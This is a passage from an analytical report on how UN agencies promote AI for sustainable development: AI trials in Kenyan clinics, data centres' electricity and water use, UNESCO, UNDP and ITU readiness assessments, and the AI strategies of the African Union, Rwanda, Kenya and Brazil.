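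Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw figures, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. In Kawangware, for example, officers with the AI saw 329 of the 353 patients. The researchers concluded that the tool was safe but did not reduce treatment failure, and that any benefit was probably modest.

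Reviewers read the notes from 2,000 visits and found that officers with the AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this finding in its headline and the result for patients underneath. But the better notes didn't lead to better use of antibiotics, or to more diagnoses of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Officers with the AI identified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes (50 per cent against 54 per cent).

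One possible reason is that officers fully followed the AI's advice in fewer than one case in five. Experts who examined 1,000 red alerts rated 92 per cent of the AI's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They thought the officer's choice to follow or ignore the advice was justified only 28 per cent of the time.

Another reason is that about 98 per cent of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. A benefit that matters greatly to one family can be too rare to change an average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the AI tool and says she would have missed the defect on any other day.

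The researchers put the cost of running the model at four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit is of interest. Their best estimate for average patients was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000, though the results are also compatible with no effect. If that estimate were right, a clinic would pay $8 in model fees for each failure prevented. The real cost would be higher, because the tool needs computers, electronic records and trained staff. Even so, a larger trial, or one limited to sicker patients, would be worth the money.

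The Nigerian and Kenyan trials both used models from the GPT-4 generation, and far stronger ones are now available. Trials will always lag behind the latest models. The Kenyan trial, for example, was published about a year after its last enrolment. Newer models may give better advice, but they won't necessarily help patients more if officers continue to set aside good advice.

### Electricity and water

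AI also has effects that count against the goals on water (goal 6), energy (goal 7) and climate (goal 13). Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, according to the ITU's second impact report. The report projects that they will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than Japan uses today. AI is the main reason for the growth, though data centres also do much other work. The United States, China and Europe account for 85 per cent of data centres' electricity use.

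The ITU's 2024 report cites a projection that AI could account for 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water withdrawals in 2027, more than Denmark withdraws in a year. Some of that water returns to its source, so the amount lost is smaller.

Forecasts of computing's electricity use have been badly wrong before. In 2020 Vinuesa and colleagues cited estimates that information and communications technology could need up to 20 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030. The current projection for data centres equals about 3 per cent of present consumption. The older estimate also covered other equipment, but the difference is still a reason to be cautious about any single number.

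Supporters of AI for development reply that AI will save more emissions than it causes. The second impact report cites a study in which AI applications in power, food and transport could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year by 2035, more than the projected emissions from AI's use of data centres. The savings are less certain than the electricity use, which continues an existing trend, because they depend on governments and companies adopting the applications widely and using them well. Among the nine projects in the report, only the Indian waste-collection system has a figure for emissions saved, 36 tonnes a year. The world would need about 90 million projects of that size to reach the lower estimate, although electricity grids offer much larger potential savings than waste collection.

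How much of AI's environmental impact to weigh against its benefits for development depends on the claim. A clinic in Nairobi that sends a few pages of notes to a language model uses a tiny share of the world's computing, and it would be unfair to hold it responsible for the rest. But the ITU's claim is about AI in general, and anyone who credits AI as a whole with speeding up development should also count all the electricity and water it uses.

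The ITU acknowledges the problem of AI's environmental footprint. On 16 November 2026, it launched the Antalya AI Pledge with Türkiye, which held the presidency of COP31, that year's UN climate conference. According to ITU (2026), governments, companies and other organizations that sign agree to power and build AI infrastructure more sustainably, to design or buy AI systems responsibly, and to support the reporting of environmental impacts. The pledge also promotes more use of AI, because signatories agree to strengthen funding and infrastructure for AI that serves climate action, particularly in developing countries.

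The announcement refers to "measurable actions" but sets no target for electricity, water or emissions. Signatories can choose further commitments that suit their abilities. Annual climate conferences are to track progress until 2030, and the ITU has published guidelines for measuring the environmental footprint of AI systems. A common method of measurement would be useful because companies could no longer choose their own. Without a target, though, signatories could keep the pledge while accurately reporting higher consumption every year.

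### From a classroom to a goal

The trials in Nigeria and Kenya show gains in English scores and in clinical notes, but neither they nor the ITU's reports measure the effect of AI on a whole goal or on all 17 together. For a successful trial to lead to progress on a goal, the tool has to work in other places, ministries have to be able to afford it, staff have to use it, and the benefits have to last and outweigh any harm elsewhere.

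The AI uses that people have adopted are also concentrated on a few goals. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a systematic review, found that 44 per cent of them bore directly on goal 9, which covers industry, innovation and infrastructure, and 27 per cent on goal 3, which covers health. None bore directly on poverty, gender equality, water, energy or life on land. In 2020, by contrast, Vinuesa and colleagues found that AI could help with every target on poverty, water, energy and life on land. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the 2020 study assessed AI's potential and the review covered adopted uses. The review may also miss indirect benefits, such as a family escaping poverty because a parent's illness was caught early.

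Global statistics can't show whether AI advances the goals. The world has fallen behind on most targets while AI has spread, but a pandemic, wars and debt have held back progress, and nobody knows how things would have gone without AI. Basic figures are also missing for some goals, so even a large effect could go unnoticed. The ITU's 2024 report puts data availability at 35 per cent for goal 11, on cities, and 32 per cent for goal 12, on consumption and production.

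It would be more practical to test individual projects before expanding them. UN bodies already list hundreds of AI projects, and many could introduce their tools in randomly chosen districts first, then compare them with the districts still waiting. Gathering the data needn't take long. In Kenya, the researchers enrolled almost 10,000 patients in 12 weeks.

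## By what means do UNESCO and the development agencies carry the vision into countries?

UNESCO and UNDP reach national governments largely through readiness assessments, standard questionnaires that measure how prepared a country is to use or govern AI. Each assessment ends in a report with recommendations, and the agency then offers advice or training to help the government carry them out. The ITU has its own readiness framework, and the World Bank can offer loans as well as advice. UNESCO's assessment has the firmest political basis because it grew out of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which governments negotiated.

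### What governments agreed at UNESCO

UNESCO's member states asked for an international text on AI ethics in November 2019. Japan helped to pay for the drafting, according to UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*. The agency's Director-General appointed a group of experts in March 2020. They worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version by early May (UNESCO, *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Governments negotiated the wording in two online sessions, each a week long, in April and June 2021 (UNESCO, *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting*, 2021), and the General Conference adopted the text that November.

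The adopted text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has 141 paragraphs, all of which governments apply "on a voluntary basis". It begins with four values (human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies), followed by ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight and sustainability. The longest part covers what governments should do in 11 policy areas, including data, gender, jobs and health.

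The Recommendation covers both human rights and sustainable development but gives human rights more weight. Laws and guidelines on AI "must comply with international law", including human rights obligations, but only "should be in line with" aims such as the SDGs. Governments accepted, under the principle of sustainability, that AI can help or hinder the goals depending on how countries apply it, and they called for continuous assessment of its effects. This position is more guarded than the ITU's hope that AI will "turbocharge" development.

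Governments also kept the option of refusing AI. The Recommendation is meant to offer societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". Under the Recommendation, public authorities should decide whether AI is appropriate before they choose a method. Nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour. Where the environmental harm would be disproportionate, AI "should not be used". But in the preamble, governments also noted that work on risks and ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation and development".

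### Long-term risk in the Recommendation

The Recommendation never uses the word "catastrophic". In its one sentence about the long term, it warns that AI systems "could challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency". That sentence is about people's self-understanding, autonomy, worth and dignity rather than their survival.

Several other passages come closer to catastrophic risk. The Recommendation states that people should make the final decision where the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death, and that governments should investigate and prevent "potentially malicious uses" of AI. It also states that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans", which treats control as something people choose to hand over. It has no passage about the fear, held by those who worry about catastrophe, that people could lose control without choosing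 to.

Paragraph 64 is probably the most useful for anyone concerned with catastrophic risk. Under it, governments and international organizations should develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety", and states and companies should fund research on potential safety and security risks. UNESCO could use this paragraph to support work on dangerous AI systems without negotiating a new text.

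The Recommendation omits catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the subject was sidelined. Governments adopted the text a year before ChatGPT appeared and limited it to ethical issues within UNESCO's mandate.

### How an assessment works

In the Recommendation, UNESCO promised a tool to help "interested" governments find out how ready they were to put the text into practice. It launched the tool in Prague in December 2022. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) describes the process, which its offices can adapt to each country and to the money available.

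A country can request an assessment, or UNESCO's headquarters and field offices can identify it as a candidate. UNESCO then seeks the support of senior politicians, so that ministries will cooperate, and sets up a national team. Ideally the team includes the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics, a company representative, civil society groups and UNESCO staff. A local consultant or research organization coordinates the work. UNESCO trains the team in the Recommendation and the questionnaire at a launch event. A workshop halfway through deals with missing information, and a wider group comments on the draft report at a final workshop.

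The questionnaire has five parts. The legal part covers AI strategies, data protection, rules for buying AI systems and remedies for people whom AI harms. The social part covers gaps in internet use, public trust, the environment, health and culture. The scientific and educational part counts research, patents, degrees and courses. The economic part counts AI jobs and investment, and the technical part covers electricity, broadband and data centres. Some indicators are very specific, such as the distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre and the number per head of "Kaggle grandmasters", who are top-ranked competitors on a data-science contest website.

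UNESCO can fill in many of the figures from public databases. Public officials answer the questionnaire, according to the website indicelatam.cl, and data from companies and civil society supplement their answers. A government therefore partly assesses itself. The mixed national team and the public data limit how favorable the result can be, but both depend on how much independence the government allows.

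The process ends with a published country report and a roadmap that suggests which institutions the country should build or strengthen. UNESCO uses the results to plan its capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, infrastructure and institutions. The methodology includes no grant for carrying out the roadmap. A government can ask UNESCO to repeat the assessment later to measure the country's progress.

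### Chile, from question to recommendation

UNESCO spent a year on Chile's assessment with the Chilean government and the firm Foresight Consultancy. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, was a partner in this work and in assessments of Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. At the time of the Chilean report, UNESCO's wider programme covered more than 50 countries, including those where work was still in progress.

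In the legal part of the questionnaire, UNESCO asks whether a country has a national AI strategy. If it does, UNESCO also asks whether anyone has assessed the strategy's results, whether it has a budget and an implementation plan, and whether a particular body is in charge. UNESCO's advice to Chile closely followed these questions. Chile already had a national AI policy, and UNESCO recommended updating it and developing governance frameworks and institutions.

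The match may have arisen because the questionnaire steered the advice, or because Chile had gaps that any competent adviser would have noticed. Either way, Chile didn't get the idea of having an AI policy from this assessment. If UNESCO had any influence, it was on the content of the next version.

Later assessments have followed the same pattern in very different countries. India's IT ministry and UNESCO presented India's assessment at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, again with support from the McGovern Foundation, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. More than 600 people and organizations contributed, and the law firm Ikigai Law was the implementing partner, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. The Netherlands has also taken the assessment,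 so its use extends beyond the Global South.

### How questions carry a vision

A ministry that fills in a questionnaire has to collect information on the topics the agency chose. The gaps appear in a public report, and the roadmap proposes ways to close them. UNESCO openly says that one aim of the assessment is to give governments evidence for stronger AI policies, "prompting them to invest in concrete areas which require further development".

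After asking whether a country has a certain law, UNESCO usually asks, "If not, is such a law or policy in the process of being adopted?" A country with no AI regulation, and none on the way, has to give its reasons. The form has no natural place to record that a government considered a law and decided against it, although the team may add unrequested details.

UNESCO, for example, asks whether a country has laws or policies to integrate AI or other digital tools into education and, if not, whether it is adopting any. It doesn't ask whether the country has considered keeping AI out of some classrooms. *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026), from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, makes a broader complaint about the "dizzying number" of indexes and frameworks for AI readiness, literacy and competence.

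The option to reject AI, which governments wrote into the Recommendation, is therefore largely missing from UNESCO's questionnaire. UNESCO does not ask about a ban on social scoring or mass surveillance, although the Recommendation opposes both. It does ask whether governments need special approval to buy AI systems and whether they must assess the impact of AI before using it in certain fields. Either requirement could lead a government to refuse a particular system. But on most of the numerical indicators, such as patents, AI courses and data centres, having more makes a country look more ready.

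The SDGs barely appear in UNESCO's questionnaire. UNESCO asks whether a country's policy on AI and the environment mentions them or ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards that investors apply to companies. It also uses a World Bank score for a country's data on the 17 goals. Mostly, UNESCO uses the questionnaire to present what a well-prepared state has: an AI strategy, AI rules, AI researchers and computing power. Searching national strategies for the phrase "sustainable development" would therefore miss most of what UNESCO passes on to countries this way.

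Publicity can add pressure on governments to improve on whatever UNESCO's indicators measure, because ministers like to be able to quote good results. UNESCO insists that it doesn't want to rank countries, but TNO, a Dutch research organization that took part in the consultations, used the headline *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI*. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes that country as a regional leader on readiness indicators.

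Much of what the questionnaire encourages, such as a data protection law, a freedom of information act and reliable statistics, would benefit a country with or without AI. UNESCO also asks repeatedly whether anyone has assessed the effect of a law or policy. The ITU could usefully ask the same about more of the projects in its impact reports. This kind of influence is not necessarily harmful, and governments can ignore the roadmap.

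UNESCO's tool has no question about catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. The closest question is whether courts and regulators can get information about the inner workings of AI systems. If the questions shape what ministries plan, a ministry that relies on this tool gets no prompt to prepare for a large-scale AI emergency. A small country that buys its AI from abroad could do little to stop a developer from building a dangerous system, but it could still decide who would respond if such a system caused harm.

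Some missing safety questions would fit easily into a development questionnaire. In November 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on capacity-building. The safety protections of AI systems are easier to bypass in some languages with little data, according to a summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. UNESCO already asks whether enough online content exists to train AI in a country's official and indigenous languages, and it could also ask whether anyone has tested the safety of AI systems in those languages.

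### What the other agencies measure

UNDP's tool is the AI Landscape Assessment. It covers the government's role in enabling AI through policies and regulation, its use of AI in public services, and ethics, on which UNDP takes guidance from UNESCO. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports that the agency had completed 26 assessments by July 2026 and had ten more under way. UNDP chose the countries based on government demand and its own programme priorities.

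In Bhutan, UNDP placed the government on a scale with five phases: Basic, Opportunistic, Systematic, Differentiating and Transformational (UN Innovation Network's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment (AIRA) 2024*). The labels describe a government's current position but also imply that it should move up the scale. A government that deliberately used little AI could only appear near the bottom.

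UNDP has since moved away from that approach. In its 2026 report, it gives no scores and argues that preparing for AI makes less sense once AI has arrived through software suppliers and public purchasing. In that situation, UNDP argues, an assessment should show where a country has become dependent, what risks are emerging, and what the country needs to steer AI towards public value. This partly answers the criticism that readiness tools treat more AI as better, although sustainable development is still the aim.

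UNDP can also do more than UNESCO to act on its own findings. Its AI Sprint initiative supports more than 60 projects in over 40 countries, according to UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend*, and includes help with national strategies in Mauritius, Ghana and Zimbabwe. In slides on its work in Europe and Central Asia, UNDP offers to help draft strategies that are "EU-aligned where relevant" and include "quick wins to maintain momentum". The same agency can therefore find that a country lacks a strategy, recommend one and help to write it. This carries a vision into a country more directly than a questionnaire alone, though the reference to the EU suggests that the vision may not be purely the UN's.

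UNDP's work on safety mostly concerns everyday harms. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) describes a separate UNDP programme on trust and safety that has worked with 11 countries and territories. Typical concerns are scams, biased algorithms, and faulty systems that delay a welfare payment or misidentify someone. In Rwanda, the programme found that institutions need to coordinate more clearly when an AI risk escalates. Similar arrangements would be useful in a much larger emergency, though UNDP didn't design the work for one.

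The ITU bases its AI readiness framework on projects rather than laws. It published the second version, *AI Ready* (2026), as an interim report in January 2026. According to CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework*, ITU staff studied AI projects that people had submitted to the agency to work out what countries and organizations need in infrastructure, skills, data, governance and innovation. This is a sensible way to learn what AI projects require, but everyone who submitted a project had already chosen AI, so it reveals little about when a country would do better without one. The ITU, which usually produces standards, hopes to turn the framework into one.

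The World Bank influences countries mainly through money, since its loans can pay for the digital services that a readiness report can only recommend. It also advises governments through publications such as *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025: Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Its statistics also reach countries through UNESCO's questionnaire, which uses the Bank's figures for access to electricity and its database of digital government in 199 economies.

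The AI Hub for Sustainable Development aims to find resources and partners for AI in Africa, rather than to assess countries. UNDP and Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy jointly lead it. It has 18 partner countries, and the G7 group of rich democracies renewed its support for the Hub in May 2026. The involvement of an industry ministry suggests that Italy sees opportunities for its own companies as well as African ones.

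| Instrument | Who leads or funds it | Scale | What it measures or provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO readiness assessment | UNESCO, with donors such as the McGovern Foundation | More than 50 countries, including work in progress | Laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure for ethical AI |
| UNDP AI Landscape Assessment | UNDP, which relies on voluntary contributions | 26 complete and 10 under way in July 2026 | Government as enabler and user of AI, plus ethics |
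| ITU AI Ready framework | ITU | Second version, still interim | Conditions that AI projects need |
| World Bank loans and advice | The Bank, for borrowing governments | Digital government data on 199 economies | Finance, policy advice and statistics |
| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Italy and UNDP | 18 partner countries | Resources and partnerships |

The agencies have different priorities. UNESCO stresses ethics and rights, the ITU focuses on standards and connectivity, and the World Bank emphasizes growth. UNDP is mainly interested in whether public institutions can use and control AI. A finance ministry that wants broadband and a justice ministry that wants a data protection office can each find an agency that agrees with it, so a country's AI policy may depend heavily on which agency advises it.

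The instruments partly depend on one another. UNDP draws on UNESCO's ethics, and UNESCO uses ITU statistics for much of its technical section. For example, UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) builds on UNESCO's Recommendation. If several agencies reach the same conclusion about a country, it may be because they used the same data and definitions.

### Less aid, and an American exit

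The United States announced in July 2025 that it will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026 (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025). In explaining the decision, the State Department objected to UNESCO's "outsized focus" on the SDGs, which it called "a globalist, ideological agenda for international development" (Commersant, *US withdraws from UNESCO again*).

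UNESCO can probably absorb the financial loss. The United States provides about 8 per cent of its budget of some $1.4 billion, according to *Here We Go Again*, from IGCC, a University of California institute. That would be roughly $110 million. In a statement on the withdrawal, UNESCO said that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018 and that it wasn't considering layoffs. But voluntary donors usually choose what to support. One charity, the McGovern Foundation, has already contributed to the assessments of Chile, Brazil, Senegal, Morocco and India, and its role could grow as government money shrinks.

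The wider fall in aid may do more damage, because it affects the work that follows an assessment. UNESCO expects aid for education to drop by up to 30 per cent between 2023 and 2027, and counts 113 countries that spend more on servicing debt than on education (Xinhua's *UNESCO warns of shrinking education aid, rising debt burden* (2026)). A roadmap that recommends AI courses and teacher training is of little use to a ministry that can't pay its existing teachers. Assessments are fairly cheap, so UNESCO could keep producing them even as countries lose the money to act on them.

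The American exit will also leave UNESCO without the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. The United States was not a member in 2021 either, when the other governments adopted the Recommendation, because President Trump had withdrawn it once before.

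## What do strategies in the Global South take from the vision, and what do they change?

UNESCO helped to write the African Union's AI strategy, but Germany's development agency was more involved in the Rwandan and Kenyan strategies than any UN body was. All three strategies repeat the promise that AI will bring sustainable development. They also aim to build an AI industry at home and rely less on foreign companies, an aim that has little place in the ITU's vision. Brazil has put the most money into it.

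### Who wrote the strategies, and who paid

The idea of an African Union strategy dates from 2019, when the Union's committee on communications asked governments to set up a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African position and a think tank that would recommend projects in line with the SDGs and Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan. The Union's secretariat held online consultations in April 2024, and governments adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) that July.

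Experts from UNESCO and the UN Economic Commission for Africa sat on the task force that guided the drafting of the African Union's continental AI strategy. The *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) credits UNESCO's "Technical and Financial support", while the final text thanks UNESCO only for technical support. UNESCO probably paid for some of the work as well as advising on it.

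Rwanda's cabinet approved the country's national AI policy in April 2023. The published summary, *The National AI Policy* (Ministry of ICT and Innovation, 2023), names the ministry and the utilities regulator as the policy's developers. They had support from FAIR Forward, an AI programme of the German development agency GIZ; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali, part of the World Economic Forum's international network. The Forum calls the centre a "key contributor", though the Forum has an interest in the credit. UNESCO, the ITU, UNDP and the World Bank appear in the summary only as platforms that Rwanda might join.

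Kenya's government followed in March 2025 with its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*. The German development ministry and the European Union paid for it and FAIR Forward advised throughout, according to *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, a page on the ministry's BMZ Digital.Global site. Kenya's government also thanks British and Canadian funders. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes better data for the SDGs, led the interviews, focus groups and town hall meetings. The strategy measures Kenya's preparedness using two sets of results, one of them from UNESCO's readiness assessment.

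Brazil worked mainly through its own institutions. President Lula asked the National Council for Science and Technology for a plan in March 2024 and received it that July. The plan, *IA para o Bem de Todos* ("AI for the good of all"), has a budget of R$23 billion, about $4 billion, for 2024 to 2028. Around 60 per cent of that is for business innovation.

The African sums are much smaller. The New Times reported in 2023 that Rwanda's policy needed $76.5 million over five years, of which at least $1.2 million was already funded. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the cost of Kenya's strategy at about $1.18 billion.

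| | African Union, 2024 | Rwanda, 2023 (published summary) | Kenya, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | African Union Commission, with a task force | ICT ministry and utilities regulator | ICT ministry, with an elected working group |
| Outside advice or money | UNESCO, UN Economic Commission for Africa | GIZ, The Future Society, a World Economic Forum centre | European Union, Germany, Britain, Canada |
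| The SDGs | Foreword, mission and choice of sectors, beside Agenda 2063 | Opening sentence only | "Sustainable development" throughout; the goals absent from the foreword, vision and principles |
| Cost | No figure | $76.5 million over five years | About $1.18 billion |
| Catastrophic risk | One mention of "existential risks" | None | Not among the listed concerns or challenges |

### Where the goals appear

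The SDGs are most prominent in the African Union's strategy, but it almost always mentions them in the same sentence as Agenda 2063. Its only alignment table matches uses of AI to the seven aspirations of Agenda 2063, and there is no similar table for the 17 SDGs. The strategy puts farming, health and education first among the sectors because both the SDGs and Agenda 2063 give them priority.

Rwanda's policy mentions the goals only in its introduction. The summary lists more than 70 activities with indicators of success, such as the number of people trained, citations of AI papers, venture capital raised, the price of cloud computing and Rwanda's place in a global AI ranking. None of the indicators measures poverty, illness or harvests. Meeting them all would give Rwanda a larger AI sector, but the government would need other data to know whether people's health had improved.

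Kenya's government includes development in its definition of AI, describing it as "a powerful tool for sustainable development" in the Kenyan context. Elsewhere, "sustainable development" is loose enough to cover almost any improvement. The government's vision is more specific in that it wants Kenya to become a regional leader in AI research and commercialization and eventually a net exporter of AI products.

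Researchers have also tried to count references to the goals. *Good AI for Good* (Theodorou, Nieves and Dignum, 2022) compared the strategies of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden with those of Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States and with two sets of international guidelines. Dignum had also worked on Vinuesa and colleagues' count of SDG targets. The team listed 131 words and phrases, taken from the titles of the goals and a thesaurus. A program then scored each term, giving more weight to those that were frequent in one document and rare in the others, and added up the scores for each goal.

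The Danish strategy touched on 15 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the Swedish and British strategies each touched on nine, and the rest fell in between. Theodorou and colleagues found no significant difference between countries, although the Nordic governments rank near the top for progress on the SDGs. Gender equality was missing from all ten documents, and they also reported a lack of explicit references to inequality.

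The method is crude, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Their terms for sustainable cities include "people", "public" and "state", which appear in almost any government document, so a high score for that goal means little. Their terms for gender equality include "suffragette" but not "women" or "girls", so a strategy could discuss women's access to AI at length and still score zero for that goal. The sample is also limited to eight countries, all of them rich.

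The African texts vary in how much they cover gender. The African Union devotes a subsection to gender equality and inclusion, with proposals for businesses led by women and for checks on how AI systems affect women. Kenya's strategy notes that women use the internet less than men and that few are in the AI field. Rwanda's summary doesn't mention women or gender.

AI was already a priority in the national development plans of 21 of the 32 African countries that UNESCO surveyed in 2021, according to the Kenyan strategy. Thirteen countries said they had launched an AI strategy, but three years later the African Union found only six stand-alone strategies on the whole continent. Governments' own reports therefore seem to overstate how many strategies exist.

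### Three explanations for the shared wording

Agencies may have supplied the language of AI for development. Governments may have chosen it because it attracts money and support. Or the countries may have set these priorities themselves before AI, in which case their governments simply agree with the agencies.

The first explanation fits parts of the African Union's strategy very well. The best evidence is material that only UNESCO would have provided. The section on media and information literacy, the ability to judge what one reads and sees, summarizes a UNESCO policy brief point by point. It also recommends a UNESCO course for officials and an annual week of events that UNESCO promotes. Elsewhere the strategy recommends UNESCO's method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems. A continental AI strategy didn't need to cover media literacy at such length, and this one most likely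 does because UNESCO staff contributed to it.

The ITU's influence is much less visible. The strategy mentions its AI for Good summit once, as background. The African Union and Kenya both quote a forecast of a $15.7 trillion gain from AI, which also appears in the ITU's 2024 impact report. The consultancy PwC originally published the forecast in 2017.

The wording that Rwanda's and Kenya's strategies share more plausibly came through GIZ, which advised both governments. Its staff also wrote most of *AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024), a handbook that GIZ published with a network of policymakers. If an outside vision shaped these two strategies, it came mostly from one government's aid agency rather than from international organizations in Geneva or Paris.

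Kenya's strategy contains evidence for the second explanation. It rates each group by interest in the strategy and by influence, which it defines as the "ability to sanction or reward" the strategy. Development partners, including GIZ, the European Union and the British and Canadian funders, are rated high on both, and the strategy concludes that they "must be involved". Citizens, counted among the customers for AI, are rated high on interest but low on influence, and the strategy advises involving them periodically. UNESCO, the ITU and UNDP aren't on the list.

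Kenyans whom the drafters interviewed were uneasy about this dependence, complaining that donors coordinated poorly and that big technology companies were monopolizing opportunities. The government also warns in the strategy that relying on foreign funding may limit the autonomy of Kenyan AI projects. Drafters who know that donors can reward a strategy have a reason to write it in terms that donors like, even if no donor asks them to.

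Rwanda had a similar incentive. Less than 2 per cent of the policy's cost was clearly funded when the cabinet approved it, so the document was partly a means of attracting money. But a document meant to attract investors would emphasize growth and a friendly market, and the policy's summary emphasizes these far more than the SDGs.

The dates support the third explanation. Kenya launched Vision 2030, the national plan that its AI strategy serves, in 2008, seven years before the SDGs existed. Rwanda's policy builds on an earlier master plan for digital technology. Mauritius published the first African AI strategy in 2018, three years before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, and Kenya's strategy quotes it as calling AI the "cornerstone of the next national development model". The Mauritian strategy came a year after the first AI for Good summit in Geneva, which could have influenced it, but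 Mauritius didn't need UNESCO's questionnaire to link AI with development.

Similar wording doesn't prove that a strategy borrowed from the ITU. Brazil's title, "AI for the good of all", sounds like a translation of the ITU's slogan, but it also matches article 3 of Brazil's 1988 constitution, which makes promoting "o bem de todos", the good of all, an objective of the republic. A Brazilian reader could therefore recognize the phrase without knowing the ITU's slogan. The planners may have had both phrases in mind, or neither.

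In the Kenyan consultation's online survey, respondents ranked the ability to develop AI above its use in the sectors that UN agencies show most often. They put research first, followed by education and training, ethical rules, health care and agriculture together, and public awareness. The answers came from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, and most respondents came from universities, charities and companies, so they don't represent the country.

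UNESCO's influence is therefore strongest in the African Union's text, especially on ethics and media literacy. In Rwanda and Kenya, older ambitions better explain the main aims. Donors paid for much of the process in both countries and probably affected the tone of the documents, and they may also have affected whether and when the documents appeared. Kenya had recognized the need for a strategy in its 2022 digital master plan, but produced one only with European money and German advisers.

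### Sovereignty, industry and languages

"Sovereignty" in these strategies means having enough control over data, computing power and AI systems to avoid depending on foreign companies or governments. The ITU is usually concerned that some countries will lack access to AI, but a country could have excellent access to an American chatbot and still have no control over the chatbot's price, the languages it supports or what happens to citizens' data.

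In its AI strategy, the African Union lists influence from AI built outside Africa as a risk to national sovereignty. It argues that AI development should depend mainly on African public and private investment "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". It also asks foreign partners for money, data and computing capacity, and proposes a regional fund that would combine development aid with private and charitable money. The strategy doesn't explain how the continent could rely mainly on its own investment while seeking this support, although outside money would be less of a problem if it paid for assets that Africans then owned.

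Kenya's plans are more concrete. The government intends to tighten rules on storing data inside the country, build three data centres suited to AI, and change procurement rules so that public bodies favour Kenyan AI products. It also hopes to open a national AI chip factory within five years, and will count the chips that Kenya makes and exports. The factory plan is hard to believe, because an advanced chip factory can cost more than $10 billion, several times the price of the entire strategy. It also needs very reliable power and water, and the strategy describes Kenya's supply of both as inconsistent. A more modest proposal, to develop small models that run on cheap devices, suits the country's resources much better.

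Rwanda plans to pursue independence differently, first by helping its companies and researchers use international cloud services, then by attracting data centres that serve the rest of Africa. A small country can gain from hosting data centres, but this plan relies heavily on foreign firms. The risk was already visible in 2023, when The New Times reported on the new policy. The article's main example of AI in use was a tool for nurses from Babyl, which had 2.6 million registered patients. Babyl was the local arm of the British company Babylon, which became insolvent later that year.

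Brazil is large enough to attempt more. Its plan includes a supercomputer intended to rank among the most powerful in the world and language models trained in Portuguese on Brazilian data. Like South Korea's "atoms for development", this is a vision of national strength in which the country should make the technology as well as use it.

The African Union also treats language as a matter of control. Its strategy describes generative AI in English as a kind of domination by the worldviews of advanced countries, and calls for language technology in African and indigenous languages. In Kenya, participants in the focus groups asked for AI that includes local languages and indigenous knowledge. These demands do not necessarily put governments in conflict with aid agencies. GIZ's programme helps widen access to African training data, and the UN Economic Commission for Africa played a key role in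 creating an AI research centre in the Republic of Congo whose aims include digital sovereignty.

Sovereignty can also serve a government more than its people. Keeping data inside the country protects it from foreign companies but may make it easier for the state to watch its citizens. Kenyans raised concerns about surveillance during the consultation. In response, the strategy promises ethical oversight, but these promises are much vaguer than its targets for data centres.

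### How the strategies treat severe risks

The African Union does mention the most extreme form of catastrophic risk, in a recommendation that its Commission lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The strategy does not elaborate, and its own list of risks covers problems such as bias, job losses, energy use, disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

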